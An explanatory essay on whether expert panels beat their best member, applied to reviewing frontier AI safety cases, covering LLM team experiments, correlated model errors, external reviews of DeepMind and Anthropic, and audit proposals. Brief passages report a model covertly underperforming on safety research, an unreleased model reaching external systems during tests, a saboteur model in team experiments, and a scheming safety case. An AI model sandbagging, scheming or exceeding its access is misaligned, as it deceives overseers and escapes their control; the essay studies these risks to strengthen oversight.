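4. **Aggregate.** The researchers averaged the final estimates in each group.

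The study began with 76 participants in eight groups, of whom 58 stayed for the second round. They answered 14 questions, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count in a standard two-minute survey of one reef. One participant first answered 60, then admitted during the discussion that this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of ten, the answer of 60 would have raised the average to about 6 even if everyone else had been exactly right.

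Discussion also removed enormous errors like this one in Minson and colleagues' experiments with pairs. Taking the median would have dealt with this error too, without discussion. But people can't learn from a median that they have misunderstood the question, which had happened with two of the 14.

The group averages almost always beat individual participants, and discussion further improved the judgments of both individuals and groups. However, every group had a discussion, so the study can't show how much people would have gained from just looking at the questions again. In the software experiments described earlier, people found more faults in a second session alone than in a meeting. The study's second estimates also came a few weeks later, closer to the events.

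A test on geopolitical questions offers a better comparison. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report that IDEA performed well against both a simple average and a prediction market. This suggests that structured discussion can improve on averaging alone, at least on questions that people can research and whose answers soon become known.

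Much less evidence supports choosing one structured method over another. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) reviewed the field in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* and knew of no sufficiently large experiment comparing the established protocols. They found that experts in IDEA studies tend to keep their first estimates unless they hear a good reason to change, and that discussion usually improves the group's judgment. They also describe one early test of SHELF, a method in which experts try to agree on a single probability distribution after discussion. The agreed answer was better than any of the three experts' first estimates, but three people are far too few to settle whether panels should seek agreement.

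The main protocols all ask for private estimates before any discussion of the answers, which fits the results from pairs. Cooke's classical model then combines those estimates without letting experts revise them, while IDEA shows everyone the group's numbers before opening the discussion. Showing the numbers first carries a risk, since groups in hidden-profile experiments did much worse when members shared preferences before facts. A facilitator could reduce that risk by collecting the estimates privately, circulating only the reasons and evidence, and revealing the numbers after the panel has discussed the reasons and evidence. None of the IDEA trials described here tested that order.

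## AI models as reviewers and panel members

An organisation that can find only six qualified reviewers can put the same questions to any number of AI models. Models can already find faults that experts miss, such as the weakness in HAWK. To reach a verdict, the organisation can combine several models' answers or follow the best model, much as it could with people, or it can put models and people on the same panel.

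### Teams of four models

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* repeats some of the classic group experiments with AI models. Each model in a team of four first answered alone. The models then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order. Finally, each answered again separately, and the majority answer counted as the team's.

Three of the tasks were the crash on the Moon, a similar exercise about a fire on a yacht, and a student election with a hidden profile. The researchers could create an expert by giving one model the official reasons for each item's rank, or all the private facts about the candidates. The scores below are distances from the correct ranking, so lower is better:

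| Task | Expert alone | Team that doesn't know who the expert is | Team that knows | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon crash | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The researchers split each team's shortfall into two parts. The identification gap is how much a team improves when it learns who the expert is. The leveraging gap is how far that informed team still falls short of the expert working alone. On the Moon task, the identification gap was about zero and the leveraging gap was more than ten points, so failure to find the expert did not explain the teams' shortfall. In the election, both gaps mattered. Discussion itself did little harm, since teams of four experts did about as well as one expert.

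The researchers contrast this with human teams, which they say match their expert's performance once the teams know who the expert is. They base this on older experiments and did not test people themselves. The three tasks also used small models from 2024, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### What a 41% loss means

The researchers also gave teams 100 questions from each of five technical benchmarks, using models as strong as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

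| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team | Team that knows the expert | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
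| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

The paper reports that teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. These figures compare the "Team" column with the last column, which counts a question as solved if any of the four models answered it correctly, even by a lucky guess. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the loss is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41.1%. To match the last column, a panel would have to know whose answer to take on every question, which few real panels could do. This is a far harder target than the best member's total, though the paper would count merely matching it as success.

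The teams scored only half a point to two points below the model with the highest total on four of the benchmarks. With 100 questions, a gap that small could easily be chance. In mathematics they scored 10.5 points below it. Two of the four models solved fewer than 40% of the mathematics problems alone, and they may not have been able to recognise a correct solution when another model explained it.

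Discussion also beat a simple vote on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, one model was right about twice as often as each of the others. Voting lost most of this advantage, but with discussion the team did almost as well as its best model.

Teams that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of five benchmarks. But the researchers used the answer key to pick the expert for each question, and no real panel gets that help. On SimpleQA, the instructions also told the team that the expert's first answer was known to be correct.

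The paper concludes that the main problem is failing to use the expert, rather than failing to identify them. This conclusion fits the ranking tasks better than the benchmarks. On SimpleQA, knowing who the expert was raised the team's score by nine points, leaving it only 2.3 points below the expert's. Failing to identify the expert also accounted for the larger gap on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. A review panel usually has no answer key, so not knowing whom to follow could be its bigger problem too.

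### Compromise and the saboteur

To see how teams lost their expert's knowledge, the researchers had another model classify what each member did in discussions where the team knew who the expert was. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of the model's labels. The labels included "integrative compromise", where a non-expert proposes a position between the expert's view and its own, and deference, where it adopts the expert's view.

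In one discussion of the Moon crash, the expert argued against moving a heating unit up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another model replied that both sides had a point and suggested ranking it eighth.

Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item 13th and the other three rank it fifth. If everyone settles on ninth, the others halve their error, but the expert gives up a correct answer for one that is four places off. The team does better than its average member but worse than its best one. On the Moon and election tasks, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), while teams that deferred more to the expert came closer to matching the expert's score. The yacht task showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

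The researchers suspect that the models are too willing to compromise because companies train them to be agreeable, but they did not compare these models with versions that lacked such training. Instructions helped only partly. An automated search for better wording produced an instruction for the other models to copy the expert's ranking exactly. This cut the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. Teams of eight fell further behind their expert than smaller teams did.

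Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. In another test, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the others, but the teams did almost as well as usual. The researchers think compromise dilutes a saboteur's opinion as well as an expert's.

This evidence is weak because there were only three runs per condition. The saboteur was also easy to resist, because its ranking was plainly bad. In a safety case review, a saboteur would do more damage by quietly dismissing a real fault as a false alarm. If only one other member had noticed the fault, the panel's habit of compromise would help the saboteur.

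### HiddenBench

Models also have trouble pooling facts when each is given to only one of them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one, four models must choose where to evacuate people. All four are told that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. Only one is told that the river is almost level with the bridge to the city, and only one other is told that a dam is about to release water. The models need to combine these two facts to infer that the bridge will flood.

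Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. The best team, of Gemini 2.5 Pro copies, reached 67.1%. Models that did well on the tasks with full information did not reliably do well on them in a team.

People had the same problem to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%.

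Li and colleagues then tried several repairs on 18 of the tasks:

| How the team worked | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra model summarised each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each member shared one or two facts and a reason against the leading option, then the team decided | 80% | 73% |
| Each member listed all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

The models could therefore use the facts once someone had mentioned them. Telling one of the four members to disagree was less dependable. On three of the tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

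*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer fix, a controller that chooses which member speaks next and what that member should do. After each message, every member gives a probability for each option. If the team's confidence rises without new evidence, the controller prompts a member to challenge the leading option. If members disagree, it prompts the one furthest from the average to explain its view. If the discussion becomes repetitive, it prompts whoever has spoken least for a new fact. The controller never supplies facts or answers itself.

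With simple fixed rules, this raised average accuracy on HiddenBench across 12 models from about 26%, when speakers took turns, to 83%. The rules did slightly better than a language model acting as the controller. Babu and colleagues also removed each kind of request, one at a time, and accuracy fell most when they removed the request for quiet members to share what they knew.

On average, the controlled teams beat even single models that had all the facts, by 13 percentage points. Much of that lead came from weaker models, which often failed alone despite having full information. The strongest model tested scored 95% alone with full information, and 100% as a controlled team.

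These tasks contain only true facts and have one right answer, so they don't show what happens when a private fact is wrong. An organisation can often avoid the problem by giving every model the whole file, but it can't give every person on a panel a specialist's years of training. The controller may therefore be more useful on a panel of people, where it could notice that the network engineer hasn't spoken, but these experiments didn't test that.

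### Ten professionals against ten bots

Forecasting gives a more direct comparison between a panel of people and a panel of models. In the summer 2026 round described earlier, the ten Metaculus professionals were statistically tied with the ten best bots. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points per question. The 2026 round had too few questions to separate the two teams, so the tie doesn't prove that they are equally good.

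Individual professionals still had an edge. Wilson reports that four of the ten beat every bot in the summer round. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten did so in the spring round, yet the bot team trailed the professional team by only 1.25 points. So pooling seems to have helped the bots more than it helped the professionals.

The spring round also compared teams of bots with the bot ranked first beforehand. On the 99 questions that the professionals also answered, that bot trailed the professionals by about 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed them by about two. Teams of 30 or more did worse. These results resemble the earlier ones for small groups of economists, though the differences among the smallest teams could be due to chance.

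Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters on a second benchmark, its own ForecastBench. But answering tournament questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, is far more routine than judging a new AI system.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Adding models to a panel is cheap, but the extra models may bring little new information. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten models that judged other systems' answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors. Under the formula given earlier, ten such judges are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, even a thousand would be worth fewer than five.

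More accurate models tend to be more alike. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models that shared a developer or base architecture. Using a different type of system may not solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically to make such judgments.

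A benchmark on Colombian law illustrates how this affects a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the right answer was often outvoted. The vote also gave the weakest models as much weight as the best, which would have lowered its score even if their errors had been independent.

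Models' errors are more correlated with each other than with people's errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini on a set of safety-related questions, but 0.41 between people and a model. By the same formula, two such models are worth about 1.25 independent reviewers, and a model with a human panel is worth about 1.4. A human reviewer may therefore be worth adding even when a second model is equally accurate and much cheaper.

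### People and models together

Having members who make different mistakes helps a panel only if it can tell which answer to take, and in the past panels often couldn't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse. Most of the experiments used older AI systems that sorted things into categories.

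Shi and colleagues tested newer models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI system was being deceptive or whether its plan was unsafe. They compared Claude Sonnet with panels of three people, whose most common answer counted as the panel's:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and the human panels 62.5%. Always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. When only one was right, it was Sonnet 55% of the time and the panel 45%, so a rule for choosing between them needs a good signal of which is right in each case.

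Sonnet's stated confidence was a weak signal of whether its answer was right. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 73% of the time. For people, the right answer had the higher agreement within the panel 64% of the time. The researchers tried 260 combinations of models, confidence measures and forms of assistance. For each, they used the rule for choosing between person and model that had done best on the test questions. Even with this hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone.

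They also tried giving raters AI help before the raters answered. In one version, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason. The panels' overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% to 61.7%), but it rose on the questions Sonnet got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong. Raters' answers became more like the model's, so they were less useful for correcting it. In the other version, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them, with a similar effect.

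This could be dangerous in a safety review. The panels recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans as unsafe without help, but with help they recognised 81.2% in the first version and 84.9% in the second.

The raters were online workers, not specialists, and the researchers had picked questions that models often got wrong. The researchers also did not treat the comparison between assisted and unassisted raters as a controlled experiment. Specialists might be better at rejecting a model's bad advice, or they might trust the advice more because the model uses their vocabulary.

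People and AI models can still do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order, with recommendations from a standard algorithm. When a language model also advised them, they did about 10% better than the better of two alternatives, people without the language model and the language model without people. The experiment used only three sequences of customer demand, but the gain was very unlikely to be due to chance variation among the participants.

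The loss of independent corrections suggests that reviewers should write down the faults they find and their own estimates before they see a model's. Shi and colleagues propose testing this order, and cite an experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them evidence without its own verdict. The panel can add the faults the model reports to its own list and check each one, however often the model is wrong about other things.

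### A developer's model reviewing its developer's case

The company that sells the hospital assistant may have its own model review the safety case, which is convenient because the company doesn't have to show a confidential file to anyone else. But if the company also used the model to design the tests or write the case, the model may repeat its mistakes when it reviews that work. The similarity between models from the same developer makes this more likely, although the studies measured that similarity on other kinds of questions.

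The company also has an interest in the result. It trains the reviewer and writes its instructions, and it could run the reviewer many times and report only the most favourable review. An outside organisation can prevent some of this by choosing the instructions beforehand and asking to see every review.

An AI assistant is an unreliable source on whether it failed its tests on purpose, and so is a closely related model that may share its tendencies. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A panel made up of copies of such a model would have no independent majority to offset the sabotage.

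Models from other companies are a better check, but they aren't fully independent, because accurate models from different companies make some of the same errors. Their developers may also be competitors with a reason to want the assistant kept off the market. Planting known faults in a practice case would catch a model that searches badly, but it could miss one that recognises the test and searches more carefully than it does in the real case.

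## How frontier AI safety cases are reviewed now

The people who can stop the release of a frontier AI system mostly work for its developer or sit on the developer's board. During 2026, outsiders gained much more access to companies' files and systems, but little power over releases. Today's reviewers fall into five main groups:

| Reviewers | What they see | What they can do about a release |
|---|---|---|
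| The developer's safety staff | Nearly everything | Advise the managers who decide |
| A safety committee of the board | What staff give it, plus whatever else it asks for | At OpenAI, delay or halt it |
| Outside evaluators with a contract | Some internal models, tools and files | Publish their findings, sometimes with parts removed |
| Government institutes | Models that companies agree to submit | Give advice |
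| Anyone else | What the company publishes | Publish criticism |

The UK's AI Security Institute is an example of the fourth group. It has tested several companies' models before release, with their consent, and has studied how developers could write safety cases.

### Inside the company

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

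The board committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had often asked for more data before a final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, considers this limited evidence that the company's nonprofit parent is trying to do its job.

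These rules are changing. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests, OpenAI began rewriting the framework and paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and doubted that AI developers could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

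OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Earlier reviews can prevent harm that happens before release, such as damage done by a model that only employees use. But they are also harder, because someone who reviews a training run has to judge a model before it exists in its final form, with even fewer test results to check.

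A company's staff know more about the system than any outsider, including things that aren't in the safety case. But they share an interest in the system's success, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

### Six outsiders and a published case

A recent experiment shows how much outsiders can find with almost no inside knowledge. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

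*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-person review of this argument. Each reviewer spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Together they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, they had access only to published documents.

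The review went as follows:

1. The team studied how other industries write and check safety cases.
2. Each member read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down concerns, including whether it seemed complete.
3. The team examined its scope, purpose and logic. Two members each took one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work.
4. The team built its own model of the system, brainstormed ways it could cause harm, and developed four of them in detail.
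5. Members checked the cited literature and weighed the test results.
6. The team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify release.

Many of the reviewers' concerns were about what the case left undefined. DeepMind had not stated what counted as severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind or by all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also the tools and memory a user might add. Anyone can check such gaps by reading the document.

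They also questioned the argument itself. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found little evidence for this in the case beyond a short analogy with human employees, and they offered two counterexamples, both accidents that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a bad software release.

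The second example, at $460 million, is less than half the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. The first example is enough to make the point, but the mistake shows why someone should check the reviewers' findings too.

The team had more trouble reaching a verdict. Two members estimated how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They left the numbers out of the main text because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They found that the exercise helped them look at the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the more important claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

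### What the first readings caught

The team's pooled notes from the first readings already included many of the problems that it later worked out in detail. The reviewers also saw from the start that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering saw more of the problems immediately.

Both findings fit the evidence from software inspections, where separate searches found most faults and the choice of reviewers mattered more than the procedure. But they have different implications for whether to use a panel or its best member. The other five reviewers added little at this stage if the most experienced reviewer's notes contained nearly everything, whereas leaving any of them out would have lost something if each person caught different things. Barrett and colleagues don't report how many concerns each person raised in the first readings or how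 many of these overlapped, so either is possible.

At the end, the team went back to its first notes and found several important doubts that nobody had followed up. For example, the case addressed whether the model could scheme, but not how likely it was to try. It also treated the ability as all-or-nothing, although a model might have it in part. Another doubt was whether DeepMind was arguing that the model lacked the ability or that human oversight would stop the model from scheming. The team might have developed these basic questions with more time, but it lost track of them during six weeks of structured work, even though its members were trying to be thorough. Faults disappear in much the same way between individual reading and the team report in software inspections. The team rediscovered the doubts only because it had kept the original list.

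The review had no control group, such as one expert given the same case for four months or six people working on it separately. Nobody knows which faults the case contained, so it's impossible to say what share the team found or how many of its concerns were false alarms. The structured work also took much longer than the first readings, so any extra findings may have come from the additional time. The reviewers also assessed the value of their own review, so they were unlikely to conclude that it had none.

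They also tried to show that the system was unsafe, and judged the case as if it were being used to decide on a real deployment. They were unsure whether DeepMind had ever used it that way or had meant it as research. This approach is well suited to finding faults because it counteracts the developer's tendency to look for confirmation. It also makes the overall judgment look harsher than one based on the standards of a research paper. The reviewers still praised DeepMind's case as clearer than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model.

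Much of the four person-months went into reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how it could cause harm. With closer contact, the team could have rejected the case almost at once and asked for the missing documents. Six people working full time could, in principle, do four person-months of work in about three weeks, but they would have less to do if the developer supplied these documents at the start.

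### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has worked much more closely with a developer, Anthropic. It has reviewed the published risk reports in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. These reports closely resemble safety cases, and Barrett and colleagues call METR's reviews the work most similar to their own.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning deliberate attempts by a model to undermine its developer's work. METR saw the unredacted version and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. In March 2026, five METR researchers published a review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

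A third review, which led to open disagreement, covered the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

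The two sides therefore agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether the model had crossed the threshold. That disagreement can matter because a company decides in advance what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. If the company has defined the threshold clearly, it should also be easier to check whether a model has crossed it than to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. METR's use of the word "plausible" suggests that this threshold left room for judgment.

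METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned. Reviewers may privately tell a company what they think much sooner, but outsiders can't use a review published this late to decide whether to object to a release.

Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR included a table of which evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

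This is better than silent redaction, but readers still can't check METR's conclusion. METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even its own researchers and Anthropic's, who had seen all of it, were very unsure how to combine it.

Barrett's team worked from public documents, so anyone can check most of its findings, but it missed whatever DeepMind had not published. METR saw far more, but outsiders have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Neither review shows whether a panel outperformed its best member.

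### Evaluators inside the building

METR's access has since grown. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

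OpenAI announced its own scheme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine how well OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The scheme has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication.

Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,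 that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the scheme and the choice of organisations, but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

The restriction on conversations may be the most serious. Groups in the hidden-profile experiments often missed facts that one of their own members knew, and here the person with the crucial fact may not even be on the panel. If an engineer knows that the company cut a test short, the assessors will find out only if they think to ask that engineer or if someone wrote it down where they can see it. Von Arx similarly said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. The company also knows from the list of approved contacts who spoke to the assessors, which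 may discourage employees from raising a problem.

METR now works inside both companies. This lets its staff compare them and learn from each, but the same group may also make the same mistake twice. If the errors in its two reviews had a correlation of 0.8, the reviews would be only as informative as about 1.1 independent reviews. An organisation that wants a second opinion on METR's judgment would need a different reviewer.

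### The Nimrod

Access helps only if reviewers use it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which an independent adviser had supported.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared most of the case between 2001 and 2005 for a project team at the Ministry of Defence. The ministry had hired the defence technology company QinetiQ as the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the case should have exposed the danger that fuel could leak onto a very hot air duct. The design had carried this risk for decades.

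Haddon-Cave found failures by all three organisations. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and presented the work to its customer as finished without making this clear. The project team did not check the work properly. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to a key meeting, then supported the case without having read BAE's reports. According to Haddon-Cave, most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for over 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

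In the pooled-search formula, a reviewer who doesn't read the file has no chance of spotting a fault, so adding one changes nothing. In practice, adding one may even do harm, because someone who learns that an independent adviser supports the case has a reason to check it less carefully. The project team had two respected companies to rely on. A panel of six could fail in the same way if each member assumes that somebody else has examined the difficult part.

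Any member could also have shown the open hazards to the others, because it did not take an outstanding judge of aircraft fires to see that a large part of the work was unfinished. The most useful question for an AI company's board to ask may therefore be who has read which parts of the file and what each of them wrote down.

The Nimrod is a single case, studied because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often independent advisers fail. Frontier AI systems also don't have 30 years of service to make people complacent, although a series of earlier models that caused no catastrophe could have the same effect. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that people would look for danger rather than for proof of safety. Barrett's team took the same approach to DeepMind's argument.

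### What the law and the companies' promises require

The main laws require disclosure more than independent review. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit that law and the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act.

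The EU code goes further, in that developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is important because the field has so few experts, and the newest systems, which most need outside review, may also be the ones that the fewest people can assess. Neither the law nor the code specifies how several reviewers should combine their judgments.

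Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Either would connect reviewers from outside the company to someone with the power to block a model, a connection they now lack.

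In December, after a meeting with the White House's AI task force, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to set up its own safety monitoring team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post). These commitments are voluntary for now. By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum internal standards for their safety controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review whether it is keeping its promises.

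These dates implement an accord that the companies signed in September. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The Ministry of Defence's contract with QinetiQ showed that a contract doesn't guarantee a good review.

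### Proposals for audits

Two proposals describe what such auditors could do. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues suggest that an outside party check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They give minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for who could do the review, what information the reviewers would need, when they should do it and how much they should publish.

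Much of this work would be fault finding on familiar kinds of question. If the framework requires certain tests before release, an auditor can check whether they were done and what managers did with the results. An accountant with no special knowledge of AI might do parts of it well. But a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. If the developer of the hospital assistant had promised 40 attempted attacks of one hour each, a compliance review would find nothing wrong with them.

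*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that auditors with secure access to confidential information should verify companies' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against outside standards. It describes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a particular system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Readers could use these levels to judge how much confidence to place in an audit.

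Cost is probably the weakest of the usual objections. If six companies each commissioned five reviews a year on the scale of the DeepMind one, the reviews would take 120 person-months a year, or ten people working full time. Reviews with access to internal files would take longer, but companies of this size could afford even several times as many people. Delay matters more to a developer racing its competitors, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether reviewers could work much faster than they did.

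Finding the right people is harder than paying them. The DeepMind review suggests that experience greatly affects what a reviewer notices, and few people yet have experience of both safety cases and frontier AI. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Training could help, as it did for the groups that practised the Moon problem individually. Barrett's team recommends that newcomers first practise on a small safety case that others have already reviewed, so they can compare findings.

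A company has a legitimate reason to prefer a small panel, because every additional reader might leak information that helps competitors or criminals. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers should state when they have withheld evidence, explain its role in the argument and show the evidence to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. A company could also let many people search the public parts of the case for faults and show the confidential parts to only a few, who would still have to reach their verdict without much outside help.

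The most basic objection concerns independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to meet the standards of a financial auditor.

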